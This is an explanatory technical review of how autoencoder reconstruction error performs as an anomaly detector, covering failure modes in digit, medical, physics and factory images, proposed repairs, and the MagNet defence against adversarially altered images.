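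The two-cluster results seem to have different causes in the two networks. In the ReLU network, the researchers think the units responsible for the area between the clusters had hardly changed from their random starting weights. In the sigmoid network, a different unit responded to each cluster, and the two responses mixed in the middle. A substantial part of the resulting band had a lower error than many normal points, though no point in it had a lower error than all the normal data. In these tests, sigmoid units removed the long-range failure but left a milder one between the clusters.

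### An image that is not a digit

The next test used real images. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. The encoder and decoder had two layers each, with ReLU units inside and a sigmoid at the output. The code had only two numbers, so the researchers could search it systematically:

1. Choose a point in the plane of possible codes.
2. Decode it into an artificial image.
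3. Run that image through the autoencoder and measure the error.

There is a small region of very low error at the point (−4.2, −5.2) in the latent space, outside the area that the training digits occupied. The image decoded from this point has some features of the training digits but does not look like any of them. Its error is 0.014, while the lowest error among the training images is 8.47, so it would pass any threshold based on the errors of normal images.

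They repeated the search with a network trained on the digits 0 and 1. This time the lowest error was at the border between the two digits, where the decoded image mixes features of both. The error there was 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-copied training image.

(These errors cannot be averages over pixels, because no pixel can be off by more than 1. They are presumably sums over the image, but the ratios are the same either way, about 600 in the first experiment and 70 in the second.)

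The comparison makes the failure seem somewhat larger than it is. Every handwritten digit has small irregularities that two numbers cannot describe, which add to its error. The constructed images came out of the decoder, so they contain only what the decoder can draw. We would therefore expect even an artificial image of a good 4 to have a lower error than a real one. More importantly, the network also copies images of nothing in particular, with errors low enough to pass.

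Sometimes we want an autoencoder to copy unfamiliar images. The network trained on 0 and 1 had another region of low error with few training images. This region produced a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which a detector should accept. The network generalised in both cases, and the error does not distinguish the slanted 1 from the mixture of 0 and 1.

The researchers searched for the failures, so we can learn little from the results about how often a real anomaly would land in such a region. The effect also depended on which digits were normal and on the random starting weights. It was not easy to find in some networks, and in others the regions vanished after one epoch of training and came back after the next. The researchers consider this instability part of the danger, since a detector can look fine in testing and still fail later.

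They recommend searching a trained network for such inputs before using it. A grid search is enough if the code has only two numbers, but a larger code would need an optimisation method that adjusts the code step by step to lower the error. An attacker could run the same search. Finding such an input shows that the detector has a blind spot, but finding none does not rule one out, because the search may have missed it.

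### Does it happen with real digits?

In a September 2026 follow-up, Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and used the other seven digits as anomalies. The network reached an AUC of 0.866, which makes it a mediocre detector but not a useless one. Its F1 score was 0.693, but flagging every image would have scored about 0.82 if the test set contained all ten digits in similar numbers.

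They then studied a modified network with a nine-number code and a second autoencoder that processes the codes of the first. They set the thresholds so that the image error and a separate check on the codes together gave about 5% false alarms. The image error flagged 95% of the 0s and 88% of the 8s, but only 58% of the 6s, 12% of the 1s and 10% of the 9s. An average over all anomalies would not show that the image error misses about 90% of the 1s and 9s.

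Yamaç and colleagues think the 1s fall within the range a network has to cover to copy 4s, 5s and 7s, as the anomalies between the two lines did. Two observations support this. The check on the codes caught 58% of the 1s, and the second autoencoder often turned them into something like a 7. However, a 1 is also a very simple shape, which could itself make it easy to copy.

The 9s are different, because 87% of them passed both checks. Some handwritten 9s look much like a 4 or a 7, so they may lie close to the surface of normal data itself, like the thief's petrol purchase. If so, changing how the network treats unfamiliar inputs would not help.

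The AUC depended heavily on which digits were treated as normal. For a plain autoencoder with a nine-number code, it was 0.893 when 4, 5 and 7 were normal and 0.910 when 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 were. It fell to 0.704 when 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 were normal, which left only 1, 3 and 7 as anomalies. More kinds of normal data therefore don't lower the AUC by themselves. Much depends on whether the anomalies resemble something the network can already reconstruct.

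### Is there an "identical shortcut"?

Some researchers argue instead that the network copies anomalies because it has learned to pass its input straight through, an "identical shortcut" that is the easiest way to achieve a low training error. Bouman and Heskes attribute this view to You and colleagues (2022), Lu and colleagues (2023) and Bercea and colleagues (2023).

*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) argues that an autoencoder cannot copy every possible input if its code is small enough. In the paper's network, one linear layer turns D features into a code of d numbers, and another turns the code back into D features. To return all possible features unchanged, the product of the two weight matrices would have to be the D by D identity matrix. This gives D² equations in 2Dd weights. If d is less than D/2, there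 are more equations than weights, so the paper concludes that no solution exists.

The conclusion is correct, but a simpler argument gives a stronger result. The product of the two matrices has rank at most d, while the identity matrix has rank D, so no code with fewer than D numbers allows every input to be copied perfectly.

But a detector can fail even if it cannot copy everything. The thermometer detector has a one-number code and cannot copy (2, 0), yet it copies (100, 100) exactly. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) found the same pattern in images in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*. Their autoencoder, trained on handwritten digits, also copied plain black images, fragments of digits and characters from other alphabets, but it could not copy a picture of a shirt. They named the problem "outlier reconstruction" and proposed a modified training method to suppress it.

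Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code for their digit experiments partly to settle this point. The code was far smaller than the limit Cai and colleagues had derived, but Bouman and Heskes still found images that the network copied when it should not have been able to, so the shortcut cannot be the only cause.

Cai and colleagues would not necessarily disagree. They acknowledge that autoencoders with small codes still copy some abnormal regions, and they attribute this to the network's ability to generalise. In their theory, the ideal code holds all the information in a healthy image and none about a lesion. Training on healthy images encourages only the first part, so they use the size of the code to limit how much else it can hold. They tested this on two collections of chest X-rays and two of brain scans. These are some of the AUCs:

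| Numbers in the code | Chest, RSNA | Chest, VinDr-CXR | Brain, Brain Tumor | Brain, BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Shrinking the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUC by more than 0.12 on both chest collections. But the best result on VinDr-CXR was only 0.613, so the problem remained largely unsolved there. The best size ranged from 4 to 32, and finding it required labelled anomalies. *Anomaly Detection in Automated Fibre Placement* (2023), on a manufacturing process for composite materials, had reported a similar pattern. Its autoencoder copied normal and abnormal samples well with a 128-number code and copied neither well with a 2-number code. A 16-number code separated them best.

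The extreme form of the shortcut seems to be rare. When Cai and colleagues tried codes above their limit of 512 numbers, the errors on abnormal images were still larger than those on new healthy ones. Yong and Brintrup's networks with wide codes did not copy everything either. They observe that most papers justify the bottleneck by analogy and never compare networks with and without one, which may be why researchers still worry about the shortcut.

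Yamaç and colleagues explain why a code can also be too small. Suppose normal data fall into ten equally common groups. All ten vary along one shared direction with a variance of 1, and each also varies along its own direction with a variance of 4. Over the whole dataset, each group's own direction has a variance of only 4/10 = 0.4, because the other nine groups do not vary along it. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code therefore keeps the shared direction and discards the larger variation within each group, so normal inputs have large errors. When the team widened the digit network's code from two numbers to nine, the AUC rose from 0.866 to 0.893.

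## What else moves the error, and do modified autoencoders correct for it?

An input's reconstruction error also depends on how hard the input is to copy. Plain or smooth inputs tend to get a low error even if they are anomalies, and finely detailed inputs tend to get a high error even if they are normal.

For a linear autoencoder, we can calculate the effect of contrast exactly. The error measures how far an input lies from the network's subspace, which passes through the mean of the training data. Moving an input halfway towards the mean halves that distance and cuts the squared error to a quarter. If the room in the thermometer example averages 1 degree, the faulty pair (2, 0) has an error of 1, and the pair (1.5, 0.5), halfway to the mean, has an error of 0.25. If an anomalous image has three times the error of a normal image, halving the anomalous image's contrast in this way will therefore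 make it score lower than the normal one.

Non-linear networks don't follow such an exact rule, but they show the same tendency, which probably explains why handwritten 1s had lower errors than 2s in Goodge and colleagues' experiment.

### A detector that works in only one direction

*Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (Finke, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly this can mislead. A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a collision. Physicists hope to find jets from unknown processes by training an autoencoder on known ones. Finke, Krämer and colleagues tested the idea on two familiar types of simulated jet. QCD jets come from light quarks or gluons and usually have one bright centre. Top jets come from top quarks, which decay into three parts, so their images are more complex.

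The researchers turned each jet into an image of 40 by 40 pixels. They trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code on 100,000 QCD jets, then trained the same design on 100,000 top jets. With QCD jets as the normal data, the AUC was 0.912. With top jets as the normal data, it was 0.365, which is worse than guessing. The network trained on top jets reconstructed them better than the other network did, but it still reconstructed QCD jets more accurately than the top jets it had trained on.

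The squared error explains much of this. A few bright pixels dominate the loss, so the network learns those first. In a typical example, it reproduced the four brightest pixels very well after about 100 epochs but failed to reproduce most of the dimmer ones, and further training hardly helped. Images with few non-zero pixels therefore tend to have low error. QCD jets have fewer non-zero pixels on average, but they are easier to reproduce even when the number of pixels is the same.

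To make the network learn the dim pixels, Finke and colleagues brightened them before training. These are the resulting AUCs:

| Change to each pixel value x | QCD normal, top anomalous | Top normal, QCD anomalous | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.365 | 0.28 |
| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 | 0.48 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.43 |
| Logarithm | 0.840 | 0.662 | 0.50 |
| Every non-zero pixel set to the same value | 0.404 | 0.704 | 0.11 |

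The last column measures how much the score depends on the training data. A score that ignored the training data, such as the number of non-zero pixels, would rank the jets in the same order both times. If it put a random top jet above a random QCD jet 80% of the time, its AUC would be 0.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, which add up to 1.

The square root and the logarithm raised this measure considerably. But the second direction improved mainly because brightening the dim pixels introduced a new bias by making sparse images harder to copy. None of these networks trained on top jets beat a detector that flags images with few non-zero pixels. The researchers also tried a loss that compares blurred images, so that a bright pixel in slightly the wrong place adds less to the loss. Without brightening, it gave AUCs of 0.928 and 0.486.

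They recommend swapping the normal and anomalous classes as a routine test, which is easy to run wherever a second class of data exists. A large difference between the two AUCs shows that the detector detects one kind of anomaly better than the other, but a small difference does not prove that it will detect other kinds.

### Models that find foreign images more likely

One might hope to avoid the problem by estimating how probable an input is instead of how well a network copies it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with models that learn a probability density over images. Their main model was Glow, an invertible network whose density can be computed exactly. They measured the density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image:

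| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |

In both cases, the model assigned a higher likelihood to images from a different dataset than to new images of the kind it had trained on. A colour photograph in this test has 3,072 numbers, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, showed the same reversal. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help, and neither would stopping the training early. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on photographs.

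A model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to its training data, because a density can be highest where there are almost no data. Suppose 1,000 features each independently follow a standard bell curve. The density is highest where every feature is zero, but a typical input has about half its features more than 0.67 away from zero. An input with all its features near zero therefore gets a higher density than almost all the data, even though it looks nothing like them.

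Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate condition for the reversal. Let p\* be the distribution of the training data and q that of the foreign data, with the same mean. Then

average log density under q − average log density under p\* ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p\*)]

Here Σ_q and Σ_p\* are the covariance matrices, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log density at the mean, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The difference is positive if the log density curves downwards at the mean and the foreign data vary less than the training data. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as the photographs but vary less, so the formula predicts that the model will assign them higher likelihoods. It also predicts that fading images towards grey raises their likelihood, and the researchers confirmed this. The formula is only a local approximation, and they worked it out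 fully only for a restricted version of Glow.

The reversal did not occur when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on photographs. It also does not carry over directly to reconstruction error, since Yong and Brintrup's plain autoencoders, trained on photographs, still detected house numbers better than chance. Low variation makes an input easier to copy, but a plain autoencoder may copy unfamiliar shapes badly enough to offset this.

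### Faint lesions and sharp edges in brain scans

In brain scans, large errors on normal tissue can hide the anomaly. Even a network that replaced every lesion with healthy tissue would blur the rest of the scan a little. Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.45 and a lesion has 0.55. Replacing the lesion perfectly gives an error of 0.10 there. If blurring causes an error of 0.20 along the edge of a healthy structure, the edge looks more anomalous than the lesion. A lesion with a brightness of 0.95 would have an error of 0.50 and stand out.

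Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, measured the effect on 800 scans of healthy young adults, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. They added a disc of uniform brightness, 20 pixels in radius, to each test image. To imitate a network that removes anomalies perfectly but copies the rest of the image imperfectly, they blurred the healthy original and subtracted it from the altered image. Even slight blurring sharply reduced average precision for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6. This range covers the most common shades of brain tissue, which has an average brightness of 0.446.

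Texture made no difference to detection. Randomly shuffling the pixels inside the disc turned the tissue into visible static, but the disc was about as hard to detect as a flat one with a brightness of 0.44. Stretching or squeezing the tissue was even harder to detect.

They then replaced the blur with trained autoencoders. When given the healthy image, networks with larger codes did slightly better, as expected, because their sharper copies reduce the errors on healthy edges. But in practice a network receives the image with the anomaly in it. On these images, networks with larger codes did worse because they copied the anomaly too, which can remove the error on the lesion.

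The discs were artificial, and a real disease may change the shape of the brain rather than its brightness. But comparisons on real scans support the same conclusion. *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2020) concluded that accurate copying matters less than a clear separation between the errors on normal and anomalous pixels. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) found a similarly weak link between copying quality and detection in chest X-rays, retinal images and photographs of skin. However, better copies did help detect tumour cells in tissue samples, a task that depends on fine details of the cells' shape.

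How much of a brain-scan detector's success comes from brightness alone? Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021), in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, tested this with a method that has no network at all. They used FLAIR scans, a common type of MRI in which lesions usually appear bright. They evened out the contrast, flagged every point above a brightness threshold and discarded very small groups of points. The Dice score in the table has the same formula as F1, computed over the points of a scan. Each method has the threshold that suits the test labels best:

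| Method | Multiple sclerosis, MSLUB data | Multiple sclerosis, MSSEG2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.271 | 0.185 |
| Variational autoencoder, with a search for the closest healthy image | 0.333 | 0.272 |
| f-AnoGAN (generative adversarial network) | 0.283 | 0.342 |
| Brightness alone | 0.374 | 0.431 |

The scores for the trained networks come from earlier publications, so the conditions may differ slightly. A far more complex transformer model beat the brightness method on tumours, 0.759 against 0.738, but not on smaller lesions. The brightness method would fail on a dark lesion. Its success on these datasets shows that a good score on them is weak evidence that a network has learned healthy anatomy.

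Recent models still have this problem. *MIRTO* (2026) evaluated three that score a brain scan by its difference from a reconstruction. With a threshold set on separate validation data, the models found 91.5% to 99.7% of large lesions but only 3.6% to 7.3% of small ones, at most 12 out of 165. They missed largely the same lesions, so combining them would gain little. Of the 472 lesions above the study's minimum size, the models missed between 123 and 137 even though the scores inside the lesion were above the median for that person's healthy tissue. These scores gave some evidence of the lesions but were too low to cross the threshold.

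Some corrections directly target errors on healthy tissue. *Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection* (2023) divided the error at each point of a PET scan by how much healthy people vary there. The correlation between the error map and the simulated disease rose slightly, from 0.441 to 0.487. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) produces two outputs for a brain scan, an ordinary reconstruction and a "healed" one meant to show the same brain without the anomaly. It compares the outputs with each other instead of with the scan, to reduce scanner noise. Blurring that affects both outputs equally should also cancel out, but an anomaly missing from the ordinary reconstruction cannot appear in the difference.

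### A memory of normal codes

Other repairs try to stop the network from copying anomalies in the first place. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, put a memory between the encoder and the decoder. The memory is a list of N codes, m₁ to m_N, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The decoder never receives the input's own code z. It receives a mixture of stored codes:

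1. Compute the cosine similarity between z and each stored code.
2. Turn the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for more similar codes.
3. Set every weight at or below a cut-off λ to zero and rescale the others so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Give the decoder the weighted sum ẑ = w₁m₁ + … + w_N m_N.

For example, if four stored codes have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.25, only the first two remain, with their weights rescaled to about 0.57 and 0.43. Gong and colleagues recommend a cut-off between 1/N and 3/N, or one to three times the average weight. The loss also includes a small penalty on the entropy of the weights, which favours mixtures of only a few codes. Gong and colleagues used 100 stored codes for handwritten digits and 500 for photographs.

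This prevents one of the failures in the thermometer example. If the stored codes lie between 0 and 2, so does every mixture of them, so the network cannot output (100, 100) and the fire produces a huge error. It is less certain to help with inputs between clusters, because a mixture of codes from different clusters can still decode to something that resembles neither cluster. The cut-off makes such mixtures less likely but does not rule them out.

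Gong and colleagues report that the method is highly effective on images, video and network data. Bouman and Heskes accept that a memory can limit out-of-bounds reconstruction, but object that it severely reduces the network's ability to copy normal inputs and makes training much more complicated. The reduced ability to copy normal inputs matters most for detailed data, because normal inputs with rare features will also lack a good match in the memory.

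### Checking the code as well as the error

The fire would also be easy to catch from its latent code. If normal codes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fire's code of 100 is 198 standard deviations away. Bouman and Heskes describe a method by Denouden and colleagues (2018) that adds this kind of distance to the reconstruction error. For a code h with several numbers, the Mahalanobis distance D is given by

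D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the mean of the normal codes and Σ is their covariance matrix. The error still has to catch the pair (2, 0), whose code is perfectly ordinary, so the two measures complement each other.

A single mean and covariance matrix cannot describe several clusters well. If half the normal codes lie near −1 and half near 1, their mean is 0. An anomaly between the clusters can then have a distance of zero from the mean, lower than that of any normal input.

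DAGMM (Zong and colleagues, 2018), which did poorly in several earlier comparisons, replaces the single mean with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves. It models the code and the reconstruction error together, so it can flag an input for a rare code, an unusual error or an unusual combination of the two. With one bell curve on each cluster, a code of 0 would have a low density, so the detector would flag it. The drawback is a more complicated model that has to fit two things at once.

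Both methods assume that an anomaly's code lies away from the normal ones. Bouman and Heskes doubt this, because the two-digit mixtures that their network copied had codes close to normal ones. With real digits, Yamaç and colleagues' check on the codes caught more than half of the 1s but missed most of the 9s. On contaminated data, a check on the codes can fail completely. Nearly all the intrusions in Hawkins and colleagues' web traffic shared one code, and a density model fitted to those records could treat that code as normal because so many records share it.

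### Training on artificial anomalies

Bouman and Heskes also discuss two methods that train the network on altered inputs. Astrid and colleagues (2021, 2024) add noise to normal inputs to make artificial anomalies and train the network to return the unaltered originals. This is close to a denoising autoencoder, except that the amount of noise adapts during training. Bouman and Heskes find the benchmark results promising, but Astrid and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain comes from the network copying anomalies less, so the method may have improved detection for some other reason.

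Salehi and colleagues (2021) add adversarially chosen perturbations to normal inputs and train the encoder so that these change the code as little as possible. If a perturbed input gets the same code as the original, the decoder produces the same output for both, so the error includes the whole perturbation. But this training uses only inputs close to normal data, so it doesn't directly constrain how the autoencoder handles inputs far away. Bouman and Heskes do not expect this training to make an autoencoder reliable, because an anomaly's code can still lie close to normal codes.

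Training with artificial anomalies also requires choosing which kinds to use. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection in medical images* (2023) notes that methods trained to recognise artificial anomalies directly may detect subtle changes better than reconstruction error does, but can overfit to the chosen kinds. In *Improved anomaly detection by training an autoencoder with skip connections* (2020), a network trained to remove artificial stains from industrial images still missed low-contrast defects, because removing a faint defect changes the image very little. The paper's alternative score, based on the network's uncertainty about each pixel, helped with these defects but located high-contrast defects in carpets and cables less precisely.

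### Raising the error away from the data

The normalised autoencoder by Yoon and colleagues adds a term to the loss that also covers inputs outside the training data. To do this, it turns the reconstruction error ℓ(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω, with Ω = ∫ exp(−ℓ(x)/T) dx

T is a positive constant called the temperature. Ω is the integral over all possible inputs, which makes the total probability equal to 1. Training maximises the probability of the normal data, or equivalently minimises

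(average of ℓ over the training data)/T + log Ω

The first term is the ordinary autoencoder loss multiplied by 1/T. The second is large when the network copies many different inputs well, whether or not they are normal.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose only 100 inputs are possible, ten of them normal, and T is 1. The integral then becomes a sum. Network A copies all 100 perfectly. Network B has an error of 0.1 on each normal input and 5 on each of the others:

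| | Average error on normal data | Ω | Average error + log Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 100 | 4.61 |
| Network B | 0.1 | 9.65 | 2.37 |

The ordinary loss is lower for network A, which is useless as a detector, while the new loss is lower for network B. The thermometer detector has zero error along an infinitely long line, so Ω would be infinite and the density would not exist.

For images, nobody can compute Ω directly, but training needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ:

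(1/T) · [average of ∇_θ ℓ(x) over the data − average of ∇_θ ℓ(x′) over samples x′ from the model]

Each training step therefore lowers the error on normal inputs and raises it on the samples x′, which come from the model's own density. That density is high wherever the error is low, so if the network reconstructs some kind of anomaly well, that anomaly should eventually appear among the samples, and training then raises its error. When the samples are distributed like the normal data, the two averages cancel and the weights stop changing.

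To draw a sample, the program starts from some input and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the error, plus a little random noise. The starting point matters a great deal because, in practice, the program can't take enough steps to make it irrelevant. Contrastive divergence, a standard method, starts from training data, so its samples stay nearby and never reach distant regions that the autoencoder also copies well. Another standard method continues from the previous samples, but these can all end up in the same few regions.

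Yoon and colleagues instead start from images that the decoder can produce, because these usually have a low error. This targets the kind of input that Bouman and Heskes found by searching the latent space. On a two-dimensional test with eight clusters, their method recovered the true density well, whereas the standard methods left a false peak or gave poor estimates. They report that it also detects outliers significantly better. Their normalised autoencoder did not reproduce several of the foreign images that an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture had reproduced.

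The method addresses the cause more directly than the other modifications, but it requires much more computation than an ordinary autoencoder because it samples at every training step. It also depends on the sampler, since training cannot suppress accurate reconstruction in regions that the samples never reach.

Normalisation is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Suppose network B copied one of the 90 abnormal inputs perfectly. Its loss would rise only from 2.37 to 2.47, because one input adds little to Ω. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a small region of well-copied anomalies could add almost nothing to the loss. Nalisnick and colleagues' models were normalised too, and they still gave very high densities to plain images. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge the same failure in variational autoencoders. The normalised autoencoder is promising, but users should still test it on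 simple inputs and with the classes swapped.

### Textures and pretrained features

Factory inspection shows the effect of texture most clearly. MVTec AD is a benchmark of product images with ten types of object and five types of texture. The training images have no defects. Adey, Akçay and colleagues, in *Autoencoders Without Reconstruction for Textural Anomaly Detection*, point out that autoencoders struggle with fine detail, so the weave of a flawless carpet can produce large errors. They compared published results on the textures with their own method. These are some of the AUCs, computed over pixels:

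| Method | Carpet | Grid | Leather | Tile | Wood | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Autoencoder, structural similarity | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Clustering of pretrained features | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| FCDD (one-class network) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Adey and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

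The structural similarity measure compares small patches by their brightness, contrast and pattern. It helped the autoencoder greatly on carpet but hardly at all on tile, where the plain autoencoder was close to guessing. Pretrained features come from a network that has already learned to classify ordinary photographs, and they describe patterns rather than exact pixel values. Clustering them worked far better than reconstruction on tile but much worse on the regular grid. These results come from the early years of the MVTec AD benchmark, before MVTec AD 2, so they do not establish how the two approaches compare today.

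Adey and colleagues avoid reconstruction. They add artificial damage to small image tiles and train the network to output the correction that would undo it. For an undamaged pixel with a value of 0.5, an ordinary autoencoder has to output 0.5, but theirs only has to output 0. At detection time they add no damage and use the size of the correction as the anomaly score. A normal carpet can then score close to zero without the network having to reproduce its weave.

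Their training loss also uses pretrained features, comparing the corrected tile with the original through a pretrained network rather than pixel by pixel. *MedIAnomaly* supports this choice for medical images. It found that feature-based scores separated normal from abnormal pixels well, even though their error maps were coarser than pixel-based ones.

Most pixels are normal, so the AUC over pixels can be high even when there are many false alarms. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) therefore mainly reports the Dice score. Adey and colleagues' method had two clear failures on full-size images of leather, tile and wood: glue on a tile and liquid on wood.

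## How is reconstruction error used to catch adversarially altered inputs?

An attacker makes an adversarial alteration as small as possible, whereas an accidental defect, such as a scratch on a factory part, isn't designed to escape notice. Detecting the alteration by reconstruction error therefore also depends on the assumption that even a small alteration moves the input off the data manifold. If it does, the autoencoder's reconstruction should lose some of the alteration and lie closer to normal data than the input does.

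*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) builds a defence on this premise. It defines adversarial examples to exclude naturally occurring inputs, which already puts them off the surface, though not necessarily far enough to detect. The premise is disputed. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) cites work arguing that adversarial examples can lie within the distribution of normal data, in which case estimating that distribution might not be enough to detect them.

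### Why a small alteration is hard to detect

Suppose an autoencoder has a mean squared error of 0.005 on a typical normal image, and the threshold is 0.01, which 1% of normal images exceed. An attacker makes every pixel lighter or darker by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best outcome for the defender is a copy without any trace of the alteration. If the alteration is also unrelated to the network's usual mistakes, its square simply adds to the error:

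0.005 + 0.03² = 0.0059

The image stays well below the threshold, and every pixel would have to change by about 0.07 to bring it there. If the network copies half of the alteration, the increase in error shrinks to a quarter, or about 0.0002. Even in the best case for detection, the alteration pushes an image over the threshold only if its error was already above 0.009. By comparison, Michelucci's shoe had nearly three times the error of the worst-reconstructed digit.

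A small change to an image's pixels can have a large effect on the classifier, because the attacker chooses the direction of each pixel's change to mislead it. A defender can therefore learn more by measuring both that effect and the difference in pixels.

### How MagNet works

MagNet leaves the classifier as it is and adds autoencoders trained only on normal images. Each new image goes through three steps:

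1. One or more error detectors copy the image and reject it if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.
2. Divergence detectors run the classifier on both the image and its copy, and reject the image if the two outputs differ too much.
3. If no detector rejects the image, another autoencoder, the *reformer*, copies it, and the classifier labels this copy instead of the original.

The divergence detector is for alterations that barely change the reconstruction error. Let P be the classifier's probabilities for the image and Q its probabilities for the copy. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

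JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. The copy loses much of the alteration, and the classifier gives it 0.2 for "dog" and 0.8 for "cat". The divergence is about 0.28. For a normal picture whose probability of "cat" falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, it is about 0.003.

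This comparison fails when the classifier is extremely confident. The classifier computes a raw score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. With two classes, a lead of 20 and a lead of 8 both give a probability of almost exactly 1, so the divergence is close to zero. Meng and Chen therefore divide the raw scores by a constant T, called the temperature. With T = 10, the same leads give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.69.

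*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) also combines reconstruction error with another measurement, how far the latent code of a variational autoencoder has shifted. Its detector applies the autoencoder to the intermediate features of a neural network, where attacked and normal features can look very similar.

The reformer processes images that are close enough to normal data to pass the detectors. Ideally, it removes the alteration without changing how the classifier labels normal images. Adding random noise might also disrupt an alteration, but it would disturb normal images just as much.

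Meng and Chen set every threshold on normal validation images, so the detectors are not tied to one known type of attack. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed each of two error detectors to reject at most 0.1% of the validation images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the limits were 0.5% for one error detector and 1% for each of two divergence detectors.

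The CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three small convolutional layers that keep the picture at full size, so it has no narrow bottleneck. Meng and Chen trained it to remove faint random noise, so it may work more as a filter for small disturbances than as a model of what animals and vehicles look like.

### What MagNet achieved

In what they call "black-box" tests, Meng and Chen assume an attacker who knows the classifier but is oblivious to MagNet. They used four kinds of attack:

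- The *fast gradient sign method* calculates for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value increases the classifier's loss. It then changes all pixels by the same amount in those directions.
- The *iterative method* repeats this in smaller steps.
- *DeepFool* searches for the nearest point at which the classifier changes its answer.
- The *Carlini–Wagner attack* looks for an alteration δ that minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ). The function f falls as a wrong class gains on the right one, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin κ, called the confidence.

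The size of the alteration can be its Euclidean length, the largest change to any pixel, or the number of pixels changed. The table shows the percentage of altered images that the system either rejects or classifies correctly. Where the paper gives two strengths of an attack, these are the results for the larger one:

| Attack | Digits, no defence | Digits, MagNet | Photographs, no defence | Photographs, MagNet |
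|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 91.1 | 100.0 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| Iterative, largest change | 72.0 | 100.0 | 11.1 | 99.9 |
| Iterative, Euclidean length | 76.6 | 100.0 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepFool | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean length | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner, largest change | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, number of pixels | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

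The first row is weak evidence that the defence works on digits, because the attack hardly worked even without it. The Carlini–Wagner results are much more impressive. Smaller alterations were sometimes harder to stop, as the example with invented numbers would suggest. When Meng and Chen halved the Euclidean size of the iterative attack's alterations to photographs, MagNet's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 76.3%.

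MagNet also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, from 99.4% to 99.1% for digits and from 90.6% to 86.8% for photographs. Meng and Chen call the drop for photographs small, though it raises the error rate from 9.4% to 13.2%.

The detectors and the reformer handle different attacks. When κ is low, the altered image stays close to normal data, and the reformer usually restores the right label. A high κ produces a larger alteration, which the detectors reject. Neither works as well at intermediate values, but Meng and Chen still report more than 80% accuracy on photographs at every κ, and more than 99% on digits.

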